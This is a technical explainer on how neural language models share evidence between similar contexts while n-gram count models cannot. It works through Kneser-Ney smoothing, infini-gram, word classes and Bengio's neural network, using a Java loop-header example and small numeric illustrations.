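# How neural language models generalise across similar long contexts, and why n-gram models cannot

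## Predicting the next token from its context

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Speech recognition software uses one to choose "I will be back soonish" over the similar-sounding "I will be bassoon dish". Chat assistants use one to write by picking a probable next word, appending it to the text and predicting again. The older kind, the n-gram model, is based on counts of which words followed which in a large body of training text. The newer kind is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the function predicts the training text well.

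People constantly write sentences that nobody has written before, so most long stretches of text occur rarely or never in the training text, however large it is. An n-gram model, which relies on exact matches, therefore has few or no examples to predict from, whereas a neural network can treat a new stretch much as it treats similar stretches from its training. Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2017) give this as one of two reasons why neural models predict better in *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness*, a review of statistical models of source code. Their other reason is that neural models can use words from further back. A model can have either of these abilities without the other.

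### Tokens, contexts and distributions

Language models process text as tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. In source code, it is typically a name, a number or a symbol such as `>=`. English tokens mostly coincide with words, but this varies by language. In the field's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German paper title. A token's context is the sequence of tokens before it. A language model uses the context to compute a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in the model's vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to 1. In the textbook's example, the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the" after the context "So long and thanks for", and almost none to words like "of" and "wasn't".

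Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. For tokens t₁ to tₘ,

P(t₁ … tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". This is an exact rule of probability and holds for any text. The approximations come in when somebody has to estimate the factors, because the later ones have very long contexts.

An n-gram model shortens the context to the last n−1 tokens. It estimates each factor by counting how often those tokens were followed by the next token in the training text, then dividing by how often they occurred at all. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a training text of three sentences, "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". With n = 2, the context is a single word. "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so the model gives "am" a probability of 2/3 after "I". It gives "like"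 a probability of zero after "I", although "I like" is good English. Practical n-gram models therefore use smoothing, which moves some probability from continuations that occurred in the training text to continuations that did not. They often do this with the help of back-off, which uses a shorter context when the longer one has no counts.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

To compare two models, researchers run both on a test text that they kept out of training and check how much probability each model gave to the tokens that actually came. The usual score is the cross-entropy, the average number of bits the model needs per token:

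H = −(1/m) × log₂ P(t₁ … tₘ).

The logarithm turns the product above into a sum, so each token adds its own number of bits. A token to which the model gave probability 1/2 adds 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 adds 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1024 adds 10 bits. Lower scores are better. A token with probability zero adds infinitely many bits, so a single unsmoothed zero makes the score of the entire test text infinite.

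Perplexity is 2 to the power of the cross-entropy, so it expresses the same score on another scale. One can read it as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among, on average. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of a toy language with three words, "red", "green" and "blue", and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of exactly 3. If a model gives 0.8 to red and 0.1 to each of the others, its loss is about 0.32 bits for every red and 3.32 bits for the blue, or 4.61 bits in all. This averages 0.92 bits per token, which gives a perplexity of 1.89, even though the language still has three possible words.

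Experiments on text tend to report perplexity, while experiments on code tend to report cross-entropy, which in bits is the base-2 logarithm of perplexity. Jurafsky and Martin trained three n-gram models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model with n = 1, which ignores the context, had a perplexity of 962, or 9.91 bits per word. With n = 2 the perplexity was 170, or 7.41 bits, and with n = 3 it was 109, or 6.77 bits. The first word of context therefore reduced the cross-entropy by 2.5 bits per word, and the second reduced it by a further 0.64. Gains are easier to compare in bits than in raw perplexities because each one-bit reduction halves the perplexity.

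Perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies, since predictions are easier when there are fewer tokens to choose from. The lowest achievable cross-entropy on ordinary text is above zero bits, because the context seldom determines the next token, but nobody knows its exact value. Cross-entropy is also an average over all tokens, so a model could improve a great deal on rare long contexts and show only a modest overall gain if most tokens in the test text are already predictable from a short context.

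### What it means for two vectors to be close

An n-gram model treats tokens as labels that are either identical or different, so the name `i` is no more like the name `j` than it is like the keyword `while`. A neural network instead represents each token as a list of numbers, called its word vector. The network uses the word vectors of a context to compute another list, the context vector, from which it computes the next-token distribution.

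A vector of two numbers can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, and two vectors are close if their points are close. Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. The distance from (2, 1) to (2.1, 0.9) is about 0.14, and from (2, 1) to (−1, 2) it is about 3.16. The same formula applies to vectors in real networks, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Another common measure is the angle between the arrows from the origin to the two points. The two measures can disagree. For example, the angle between (2, 1) and (4, 2) is zero because they point in the same direction, but the points are about 2.24 apart.

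Closeness is useful because it comes in degrees and does not require a shared token. *Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages* (2015) illustrates this with the phrases "the grey clouds" and "the blue sky". To an n-gram model, they have only "the" in common. If the vectors of "grey" and "blue" are close, and those of "clouds" and "sky" are too, the two phrases can lead to similar predictions for the next word. The words' spelling does not make their vectors close, so the closeness has to come from training. Learned similarity is closeness between context vectors that results from training and not just from the contexts ending in the same tokens.

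### Two loops that differ only in their names

Allamanis and colleagues explain the advantage of neural models with a small piece of code. A `for` loop repeats a block of instructions, and its header sets up a counter. The header

`for(int i=N; i>=0; i--)`

starts the counter `i` at the value `N`, continues as long as `i` is at least 0, and lowers `i` by one after each round. The header

`for(int j=M; j>=0; j--)`

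does the same with other names. Any programmer would recognise them as the same loop.

A lexer, the program that splits source code into tokens, turns each header into 14 tokens. The survey does not name a programming language, but both headers are valid Java. Under the rules in Oracle's *Lexical Structure*, the lexer always takes the longest possible token, so `>=` and `--` each count as one. Each bracket and semicolon is also one token.

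| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `i` loop | `for` | `(` | `int` | `i` | `=` | `N` | `;` | `i` | `>=` | `0` | `;` | `i` | `--` | `)` |
| `j` loop | `for` | `(` | `int` | `j` | `=` | `M` | `;` | `j` | `>=` | `0` | `;` | `j` | `--` | `)` |

The headers agree at ten positions and differ at four (4, 6, 8 and 12). Counting back from the end, they share only `--` and `)` before the first mismatch. Allamanis and colleagues call the model a 13-gram model, but by the usual definition such a model uses only the last 12 tokens, so it would miss `for` and the opening bracket. Covering the whole header would require n = 15. The miscount doesn't affect the argument, because all four differing tokens are among the last 12.

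In most code, the token straight after the header is an opening brace, `{`, which begins the block of instructions. The variable names don't affect this token, so a good model should give nearly the same next-token distribution after both headers.

The other prediction comes a little later. Suppose the block begins with `a[`, where `a` is an array (a numbered list of values) and the number of the wanted item follows the square bracket. The next token is very probably `i` in the `i` loop and `j` in the `j` loop, so a good model should give clearly different distributions for the two. The loop variable's name last occurred six tokens back, at position 12, and every further instruction before `a[` adds to that distance.

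The two loops' context vectors must be similar in whatever respect determines the brace, but each must still encode which index variable its loop uses. If a network gave both loops the same vector throughout, it would predict the brace correctly, but it would also have to give `i` the same probability after `a[` in both loops, and likewise for `j`.

### The survey's two reasons

Allamanis and colleagues give two reasons for the advantage of recurrent networks, which read a text token by token and carry a running context vector along. First, the vector can retain information from much earlier in the text, whereas an n-gram model uses only the previous n−1 tokens. Second, recurrent networks can learn "a much richer notion of similarity across contexts". For example, even a large collection of code may contain few copies of the exact `i` loop header, and a simple n-gram model cannot make up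 for that with its counts of what follows the `j` header. A neural network can apply what it learned from the `j` header if training has given the two headers similar vectors.

Jurafsky and Martin also write that n-gram models cannot generalise from training text to test text unless the words are identical. They list the number of parameters, which grows exponentially with n, instead of reach. The two limitations are closely related, because this growth is a large part of why n stays small in practice, and a small n limits how many preceding words the model can use.

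A language model can have long reach without learned similarity, or the reverse. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes a neural n-gram model, a network that computes its context vector from only the last n−1 words. It can learn that "kitten" and "puppy" behave alike, but its reach is the same as an ordinary n-gram model's. Infini-gram, a system that Jurafsky and Martin mention, looks up exact matches of any length in collections of 5 trillion tokens, so its reach has no fixed limit, but it has no learned similarity. An experiment that compares a recurrent network with, for example, a 5-gram model changes both properties at once. If the network has a lower cross-entropy, that result alone is not enough to determine which property caused the improvement.

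Allamanis and colleagues introduce their two reasons with the word "Intuitively" and do not claim to have settled the question. They report no measurements for the loop example, such as how often such headers occur, how far apart a trained network places their vectors, or what probabilities it gives the next token. Predicting the brace may not even require learned similarity, since `--` followed by `)` already makes a brace a good guess. The survey does state that neural models usually predict better than n-gram models, though they take much more computation to train and usually need orders of magnitude more data. That result would hold whichever of the two reasons accounted for most of it.

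Today's leading language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to draw directly on earlier tokens. However, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven strong models with downloadable weights, five of which combine attention with recurrent layers. Researchers worked out much of the explanation for how neural language models generalise by studying earlier designs, especially recurrent networks.

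## Why counting fails on rare long contexts

An unsmoothed n-gram model estimates the probability of a token w after a context c as C(c w) / C(c), where C(x) is the number of times the string x occurs in the training text. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* proves that these estimates give the training text the highest probability an n-gram model can give it. The proof solves for each context's probabilities separately, so the counts after one context have no effect on the estimates after any other.

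The book's example is a training text that contains "We are going to the shelter to adopt a dog", "… a puppy" and "… a kitten", but not "… a cat". The ratio gives "cat" a probability of zero after "adopt a", although cats are as common in shelters as dogs. The three sentences are also little help in estimating the probability of "We went to a nearby shelter and adopted a kitten", which means much the same in different words.

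### A table that is almost entirely empty

A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ different n-grams. With 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible pairs and 10²⁰ possible 5-grams. A training text of a million words contains at most a million different 5-grams, so at most one in 10¹⁴ entries in the full table is nonzero. The main problem is that the model has no examples of the other 5-grams from which to estimate their probabilities. Storage is a smaller problem, because a program needs to store only the n-grams that occur.

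According to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (2026), Shakespeare's complete works have 884,647 tokens and 29,066 different words, which allow about 7 × 10¹⁷ possible 4-grams. Only six different tokens follow "It cannot be" in these works. One of the random sentences Jurafsky and Martin generated from a 4-gram model of this text was "It cannot be but so", which appears word for word in *King John*.

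Most possible 5-grams are gibberish, so an empty table doesn't by itself prove that the model will do badly on real text. A better measure is the hit rate, the share of n-grams in a test text that also occur in the training text. *N-gram Language Modeling Using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio, 2017) reports this rate for the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, with about one million words for training and 82,430 for testing. About 6% of the test words were outside the 10,000-word vocabulary and shared a single "unknown" token, so the hit rate for n = 1 is 100%.

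| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (%) | 100 | 81 | 42 | 18 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Hit rate as a share of the rate for n−1 (%) | – | 81 | 52 | 43 | 48 | 58 | 66 | 76 | 80 |

A 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it. Those four words appear together in the training text for only about 18% of positions in the test text, and the full five-word sequence, including the word that actually came next, appears for only 8.6%. For 9-grams, that figure falls to 2%. Padding the start of each sentence with markers raises it to 11.5%, but a padded 9-gram may contain only one real word.

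The bottom row is each hit rate divided by the one before it. It estimates how often the training text also contains the right next word when it contains the preceding n−1 words. This share falls to 43% and then rises to 80%. A long match is therefore quite informative, but the training text contains the last eight words at only about one position in forty.

### Interpolated Kneser-Ney smoothing

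At most positions, the prediction depends on how the model uses shorter contexts. Around 2000, a version of interpolated Kneser-Ney smoothing became the standard method for doing this. The textbook appendix *Kneser-Ney Smoothing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) builds the method up from the simpler idea of subtracting a fixed amount from every count.

We subtract because small counts are usually a little too high. Kenneth Church and William Gale counted word pairs in 22 million words of newswire, then counted the same pairs in another 22 million. Pairs that occurred four times in the first text averaged 3.23 occurrences in the second, and pairs that occurred nine times averaged 8.26. The drop was close to 0.75 for every count from 2 to 9. Pairs that occurred once in the first text averaged 0.448 in the second, and pairs that never occurred in the first averaged 0.000027.

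Suppose that a training text of 10,000 words contains "reading" eight times: five times before "room", twice before "list" and once before "lamp". The task is to predict the last word of "I can't see without my reading …", a sentence from the appendix. (The counts here are invented.)

The model first subtracts the discount d = 0.75 from each count and divides by 8, which gives "room" 4.25/8 = 0.531, "list" 1.25/8 = 0.156 and "lamp" 0.25/8 = 0.031. These add up to 0.719. The remaining 3 × 0.75/8 = 0.281 is the weight λ, which the model spreads over the whole vocabulary.

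The obvious way to spread it would be by how common each word is. But if "Kong" occurs 100 times in the text and "glasses" 30 times, "Kong" would get more than three times as much, even though it occurs only after "Hong". Kneser-Ney smoothing instead counts how many different words come directly before each word. Say the text has 5,000 different word pairs, and "glasses" comes after 20 different words. Its continuation probability is 20/5,000 = 0.004, while that of "Kong" is 1/5,000 = 0.0002. After "reading", "glasses" gets 0.281 × 0.004 ≈ 0.0011 and "Kong" gets about 0.00006. In full, for a word w after a word v,

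P(w | v) = max(C(v w) − d, 0) / C(v) + λ(v) × P_continuation(w).

For longer contexts, the formula applies recursively. The discounted counts come from the full context, and λ multiplies the Kneser-Ney estimate for the context without its oldest token, which is computed the same way from a still shorter context. The recursion ends with single words and a small equal share of probability for every word in the vocabulary. Below the top level, the model replaces each string's ordinary count with a continuation count, the number of different tokens that come directly before that string. If a context never occurs, the model uses only the estimate for the next shorter one.

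Katz smoothing, an older method, uses the shorter context only for tokens that never follow the longer one. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (Goodman, 2001) compared it with Kneser-Ney smoothing for n up to 20. Katz smoothing did best at around n = 3 and then got worse, because it handles counts of one badly and a longer n-gram is more likely to occur just once. Kneser-Ney smoothing levelled off instead. Chelba and colleagues also found that a Kneser-Ney model did no better on the Treebank with n = 9 than with n = 5, which they attributed to the falling hit rates.

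### Similarity as a shared ending

These methods differ in their discounts and weights, but all shorten a context by dropping its oldest token first. The simplest is "stupid backoff", which multiplies the score by a fixed factor, typically 0.4, for each token it drops.

This order determines which contexts can share evidence. Suppose two contexts agree on their last k tokens and differ at the token before those. They share counts for every length up to k and have separate counts for every greater length, so what a back-off model learned from one context can affect its predictions after the other only through their k shared tokens. No amount of training changes this. Better discounts and weights change how much the model relies on each length, but they do not let it use any similarity beyond the shared ending.

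An example from Goodman shows how poor this measure can be. A model has to predict "time" after "Show John a good", and its training text contains "Show Stan a good time". The two contexts share three of their four words, but only "a good" counts as a match because the names before it differ. Many quite different phrases also end in "a good", and across all of them "time" is not very likely to come next.

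### The two loop headers under back-off

The `i` and `j` loop headers have the same problem. They agree at 10 of 14 positions, but their shared ending is only `--` and `)`, so k is 2.

Suppose the training code contains the `j` header many times but never `i--)`. A 15-gram Kneser-Ney model predicting the token after the `i` header finds no counts for the full 14-token context. It drops tokens one at a time until only `--` and `)` remain, where it uses continuation counts. If `-- ) {` occurs after six different variable names and `-- ) ;` occurs after two (as in the function call `f(n--);`), the brace's discounted share is (6 − 0.75)/8 = 0.656. The weight λ is 2 × 0.75/8 = 0.188. If the brace has a probability of 0.4 after `)` alone, its total probability is 0.656 + 0.188 × 0.4 ≈ 0.73.

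That is a decent prediction, but very little of it comes from the `j` header. The name `j` is one of the six names before `-- ) {`, and it adds one to the continuation count whether the training code has one copy of the loop or a thousand. The model gets the brace right because `--` and `)` are good evidence by themselves, and it would make the same prediction if the rest of the header were different.

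The index variable is harder to predict. After `a[` inside the block, the last six tokens are `i -- ) { a [` in one loop and `j -- ) { a [` in the other. A 5-gram model uses only the last four, `) { a [`, which are the same in both loops, so it must give `i` the same probability in each. A 7-gram model uses all six, including the name. But if the training code never contains `i -- ) { a [`, the model falls back on `-- ) { a [`. The `j` loops in the training code supply many examples of that shorter context followed by `j`, so the model wrongly favours `j` in the `i` loop.

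A count table can record that `j` follows `j -- ) { a [`, and it can have a similar entry for every other name in the training code. But it cannot represent the general rule that the loop's own variable probably comes next. Cache models capture part of this rule by raising the probability of recently used tokens, using a mechanism separate from the table.

### What trillions of tokens change

A larger training text fills in more of the table. Goodman trained Kneser-Ney models on between 100,000 and 284 million words of business news. With 100,000 words, performance levelled off at n = 3. With the full 284 million, going from n = 4 to n = 5 still reduced the cross-entropy by 0.06 bits per word, and going on to n = 6 and n = 7 reduced it by a further 0.02 and 0.01. Training on nearly 3,000 times as much text made two or three more words of context useful.

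*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) used far more text and removed the limit on n. A table of all the 5-grams in 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes, and tables for longer n-grams would be larger still. Infini-gram instead stores the text itself and a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there.

The paper illustrates this with the string "aabaca". Sorted, its six endings are "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca", which start at positions 6, 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5. Endings that begin with the same letters are next to each other in this list. The count of "a" is therefore the number of entries from the first that begins with "a" to the last, which is 4. The program finds those two entries by repeatedly halving the part of the list it searches, which takes about 40 halvings for 1.4 trillion tokens. The text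 and array together take up 7 bytes per token, or about 10 terabytes for 1.4 trillion tokens, and counting an n-gram of any length takes less than 20 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues built such indexes for 5 trillion tokens in all.

To predict a token, infini-gram finds the longest ending of the context that occurs at least once in its text. It then estimates each token's probability by dividing the number of times the token follows that ending by the number of times the ending occurs. It does no smoothing, so it often gives the actual next token a probability of zero, which would make its perplexity infinite. Liu and colleagues reported perplexity only for mixtures with neural models. For infini-gram alone, they measured accuracy, counting a prediction as right if the actual next token had a probability above 0.5.

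"Infini-gram: Scaling Unbounded n-gram Language Models to a Trillion Tokens" tests a model that finds the longest ending of the context that occurs in its training text, then predicts the next token by counting what followed that ending. The training text was 360 billion tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text and code. The test documents came from a held-out part of the same collection, and training documents that overlapped heavily with it were removed. Infini-gram predicted 47% of tokens correctly, against 29% for a 5-gram model with the same training text. Accuracy rose with the length of the match and was above 75% when at least 15 tokens matched. For more than half of all tokens, the matched ending had only one continuation in the training text, and accuracy on those tokens was also 75%. How often the matched ending occurred made little difference to accuracy.

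These results show that much text is repetitive, and that a 5-gram model ignores a lot of useful evidence. But the 75% figure applies only where a long match exists, and those places are probably easier than average because they include stock phrases, quotations and boilerplate. Infini-gram was good at completing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases such as "born in" and names such as "Trinity College" once they had begun. It was weak at predicting the first token of a name, which depends on what the passage is about. When Liu and colleagues used it to help generate text, it sometimes produced completely irrelevant tokens.

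In the infini-gram experiment, half of the tokens had a longest match of six tokens or fewer. In the Treebank, the hit rate is 81% for two words and 42% for three, so the typical longest match was two words. Infini-gram had 360,000 times as much training text, but its typical match was only about four tokens longer. The difference is smaller in words, because infini-gram's tokens are often only parts of words. The comparison is rough, since the two experiments used different kinds of text.

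More data would help with the `i` header, which is so common that trillions of tokens probably contain it many times. It would help less with a loop over `rowIdx` that starts at `lastDirtyRow`, because programmers keep inventing names and each new one breaks the match at the same place. Infini-gram would then again match only `--` and `)`, however many similar loops its index contained.

### Adding similarity by hand

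Researchers knew about this weakness long before neural models became common, and they tried to give count models other ways to treat contexts as alike. The best-known way is to group words into classes. In Goodman's example, the training text contains "party on Wednesday" and "party on Friday" but not "party on Tuesday". If all three days belong to a class WEEKDAY, the model can first predict the class and then the word:

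P(Tuesday | party on) = P(WEEKDAY | party on) × P(Tuesday | party on, WEEKDAY).

As long as each word has exactly one class, this equation is exact. The benefit comes from smoothing, since the model has good counts for weekdays after "party on" and can estimate the share of Tuesdays from other contexts. Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM had gone further in 1992. Their model replaces the context words with classes too, and chooses the word from its class without looking at the context:

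P(w | c) ≈ P(class of w | classes in c) × P(w | class of w).

A program chooses the classes by searching for the grouping that best predicts the training text. People still fix the form of the similarity in advance, by requiring each word to belong to one class whatever the context. Even then, a single grouping can be unsuitable. "A" and "an" follow much the same words, so they should share a class when the model is predicting them. But hardly any word can follow both, so they should be in different classes when the model uses them to predict the next word. Goodman's program therefore made a separate grouping for each use.

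Adding a class-based model to an ordinary 3-gram model reduced the cross-entropy by about 0.2 bits per word on small training texts, but only about 0.1 bits on the largest. The gain shrank because a larger text has more counts for the words themselves. Classes also don't stop the table from growing exponentially with context length. With 1,000 classes in place of 10,000 words, there are still 10¹⁵ possible 5-grams, so counts for long contexts are almost as sparse as before.

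Classes solve half of the problem in the loop example. If `i` and `j` share a class, and `N` and `M` do too, the two headers become the same sequence of classes, so the model can use its counts of what followed the `j` header to predict the brace after the `i` header. But after `a[`, Brown's formula predicts the class of variable names and then weights each name by its overall frequency. It gives `i` the same probability in both loops because their class sequences are identical. Mixing in an ordinary n-gram model makes the prediction depend on the actual names again, but only when the context exactly matches one the model has counted.

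The builder of a model can also keep both the word and its class and choose which to drop first. Goodman tested a model that backs off from "party" to EVENT before it drops that position altogether, and found it was not much better than Brown's. Factored language models, which Jeff Bilmes and Katrin Kirchhoff introduced in 2003, extend the idea to any set of features, such as a word's stem, its grammatical ending and its part of speech. In their first tests, 2-gram models of this kind sometimes had a lower perplexity than well-tuned 3-gram models. But if two context words have three features each, the six features can be dropped in 720 different orders, and the builder or a search program has to find a good one. The model also doesn't learn the features, so they have to be supplied from outside.

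Skipping models deal with "Show John a good time" by leaving a gap in the context, so that "Show … a good" matches whether the name is John or Stan. They then mix the result with an ordinary 5-gram model. Goodman tried several sets of gaps and did not find the results "particularly encouraging". The gains peaked at around 10 million words of training text and then declined, because with more text there were fewer cases where a skipping model helped and the plain 5-gram model did not. A model with seven different arrangements of the context beat the best simpler one by less than 0.01 bits.

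A pattern that skips positions 4, 6, 8 and 12 makes the two loop headers identical. But a 14-token context has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible patterns, and a header with one more token needs a different one. The first pattern is also useless for predicting the index variable, because it skips every occurrence of the name.

Goodman then combined classes, gaps, caches, 5-grams and separate models for different types of sentence. Trained on 100,000 words, the combination reduced cross-entropy by one bit per word compared with a Katz 3-gram model, and much of that reduction came from the cache. With 284 million words of training text, the reduction was about 0.76 bits per word. By a rough estimate, the full model would have been 32 times the size of an ordinary 3-gram model.

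Such methods performed about as well as the first neural language models. On the data that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had used for their neural models, Goodman's best count model reached a perplexity of 254.6, and the best neural network reached 258. The count model was a 5-gram model that combined words with classes and had no cache. Goodman called the difference meaningless and thought the network's results were very good, since the network was relatively simple and relied on a weak 3-gram model for rare words.

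Goodman also described grouping whole contexts, rather than single words, into classes. "On Wednesday" and "late tomorrow" could both belong to a class TIME. The two phrases have no word in common, and "on" is nothing like "late", so neither word classes nor gaps would group them. Goodman did not test the idea, noting that it raised "many difficult issues".

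## How word vectors let evidence spread between similar contexts

*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent, 2000) describes a network that achieves something similar to Goodman's 2001 suggestion of grouping whole contexts, but without classes. The network computes a vector for each context and makes similar predictions for contexts with similar vectors. A 2003 paper with the same title, by Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, gives a fuller account. The network uses only the last n−1 tokens, so any advantage it has over an n-gram model with the same n cannot come from a longer window.

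### From word vectors to probabilities

The network stores a word vector e(t) for every token t in its vocabulary, usually with 30 to 100 numbers. To predict what follows a context c, it looks up the vectors of the last n−1 tokens and joins them end to end into one long list x. With n = 5 and 30 numbers per word, x has 120 numbers. The rest of the calculation takes three steps:

h(c) = tanh(Ax + q)

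s(v, c) = u(v) · h(c) + b(v)

P(v | c) = exp(s(v, c)) / Σₖ exp(s(k, c))

The first line, the hidden layer, computes weighted sums of the numbers in x, using the weights in the table A, and adds the constants in q. The function tanh then maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. These values form the context vector h(c).

The second line gives every token v in the vocabulary a score. The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the products. Each token has a constant b(v) and an output vector u(v), which is separate from its word vector. The third line is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

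Without the hidden layer, each context word would add the same amount to each score whatever the other words were. Such a model could not learn that "hot dog" makes "bun" likely even though neither word does so alone. Some of the 2003 networks had both a hidden layer and direct connections from x to the scores.

The largest network in the 2003 experiments had a vocabulary of 17,964 words and n = 6. It had about 11.9 million adjustable numbers, while there are about 3 × 10²⁵ possible 6-grams over that vocabulary. One more word of context would add 6,000 weights to A and about 1.8 million direct connections, but multiply the number of possible n-grams by 17,964.

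### The smoothness argument

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a training text that contains "The cat is walking in the bedroom". A good model should give "A dog was running in a room" almost the same probability. The network can do this if corresponding words, such as "cat" and "dog", have similar vectors. The probabilities are a smooth function of the word vectors, so a small change in the vectors makes a small change in the probabilities.

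Six of the seven words have a counterpart in the other sentence, so one training sentence supports 2⁶ = 64 sentences, including itself. This number grows exponentially with sentence length, as does the number of possible n-grams.

If no score changes by more than 0.05, no softmax probability changes by more than about 10.5%. The earlier steps have no such fixed limit, because large weights can turn a small difference in x into a large difference in the scores. In the loop example, the model needs both small and large effects, since exchanging `i` for `j` should hardly affect the prediction of the brace but should change the name predicted after `a[`.

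Smoothness doesn't explain why "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors. In the 2003 experiments, the word vectors started as random numbers.

### How "three groups" gets a fair probability

Cho (2015), in *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation*, explains the similarity using the phrases "three teams", "four teams" and "four groups" from a tiny training text. Each context is a single word. "Three groups" never occurs, so its unsmoothed count is zero.

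"Three" and "four" both come before "teams", so their context vectors must both have a large inner product with the output vector of "teams". Cho concludes that training places the two context vectors close together. "Teams" and "groups" both come after "four", so their output vectors also become similar. "Groups" therefore gets a high score after "three".

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the output vectors are (2, 1) for "teams", (2, 0.5) for "groups" and (−2, 2) for "are". Suppose also that every constant b(v) is zero and that these are the only possible next words. The third context, "There", comes before "are" in Cho's text.

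| Context | Context vector | P(teams) | P(groups) | P(are) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| four | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| There | (−0.3, 0.8) | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.82 |

After "three", the score of "groups" is 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.8, while "teams" scores 2.0 and "are" scores −0.8. The exponentials of the three scores are 6.05, 7.39 and 0.45. Dividing by their sum gives "groups" a probability of 6.05/13.89 = 0.44. Kneser-Ney smoothing would also give "three groups" some probability, but it would not use the resemblance between "three" and "four".

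Cho writes that the network "must" place "three" and "four" close together, but the equations don't require this. Two contexts give a word the same score whenever the difference between their vectors is at right angles to the word's output vector, even if the two context vectors are far apart. In fact, the model that best fits these three phrases gives "teams" a probability of 1 after "three" and "groups" a probability of 0.

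If the context vectors stayed as close as those in the table, the network could approach that fit only with extreme weights. To make "teams" 99 times as likely as "groups" after "three" but equally likely after "four", it would need output vectors for the two words at least 32 units apart, compared with 0.5 in the example. Further training could also move the context vectors apart. The network therefore gives "three groups" a fair probability only if something prevents a perfect fit. Bengio and colleagues penalised large weights and, on the smaller of their two training texts, stopped training when performance on separate validation text stopped improving. A realistic text would also contain many other words that follow both "three" and "four".

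### How one training step changes other contexts

Suppose the network trains on a context c followed by the token w. The step adjusts the weights to increase log P(w | c), using the natural logarithm. For each token v, the rate at which this quantity grows with the score s(v, c) is

1[v=w] − P(v | c),

where 1[v=w] is 1 if v is the token that came and 0 otherwise. The right token's score therefore goes up, and every other score goes down in proportion to the probability the network gave that token. Since the score is u(v) · h(c) + b(v), the corresponding rate for the output vector is the same number times h(c). A step of size r changes u(v) into

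u(v) + r × (1[v=w] − P(v | c)) × h(c).

The network uses the same output vectors for every context. To find the effect on another context c′, we take the inner product of the change with h(c′):

change in s(v, c′) = r × (1[v=w] − P(v | c)) × (h(c) · h(c′)).

This is exact if the step adjusts only the output vectors. If it also adjusts b(v), the score of v changes by the same extra amount, r × (1[v=w] − P(v | c)), in every context.

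One more training step on "four groups", using the numbers in the table and r = 0.5, also changes the scores after "three". Before the step, the network gives "groups" a probability of 0.454 after "four", so the error for "groups" is 0.546. The errors for "teams" and "are" are −0.527 and −0.019. The inner product of the vectors of "four" and "three" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.84. The score of "groups" after "three" therefore rises by 0.5 × 0.546 × 0.84 = 0.23, and that of "teams" falls by 0.22.

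| Context | Inner product with "four" | P(groups) before | P(groups) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| four | 0.90 | 0.454 | 0.571 |
| three | 0.84 | 0.436 | 0.544 |
| There | −0.03 | 0.074 | 0.073 |

A single example of "four groups" raises the probability of "groups" after "three" almost as much as after "four", and hardly changes it after "There". In a plain count table, the example would change the probability only after "four".

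The count table corresponds to a network that represents each context as a vector with a 1 in that context's own coordinate and 0 everywhere else. The inner product of two such vectors is 1 if the contexts are identical and 0 otherwise. Adding a coordinate for every shorter ending roughly corresponds to back-off, because the inner product then grows with the number of tokens two contexts share at the end. In both cases the vectors are fixed before training, whereas the neural network learns them.

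The inner product also depends on the vectors' lengths. It is 0.80 for (0.8, 0.4) with itself, but 0.84 for (0.8, 0.4) with the slightly longer (0.9, 0.3). The influence of one example on another also depends on the prediction gap, which is the difference between the model's prediction and the target. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) breaks this influence into similarity, the prediction gap, and a normalisation term that converts changes in scores into changes in probabilities. As P(w | c) approaches 1, the prediction gap shrinks to zero, and further copies of the example have almost no effect on other contexts.

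### What the lower layers add

A normal training step also adjusts A, q and the word vectors. The error passes back through the output vectors to the context vector, and the direction that would raise log P(w | c) fastest is

u(w) − Σᵥ P(v | c) u(v).

This points from the average output vector, weighted by the current probabilities, towards the output vector of the token that came next. The training step adjusts the lower layers to move h(c) roughly in that direction. Training on "three teams" and "four teams" therefore pulls both h(three) and h(four) towards u(teams). Training on "four teams" and "four groups" adds a multiple of h(four) to the output vectors of both "teams" and "groups". These updates explain why the similarities Cho describes tend to arise, though the equations don't guarantee them.

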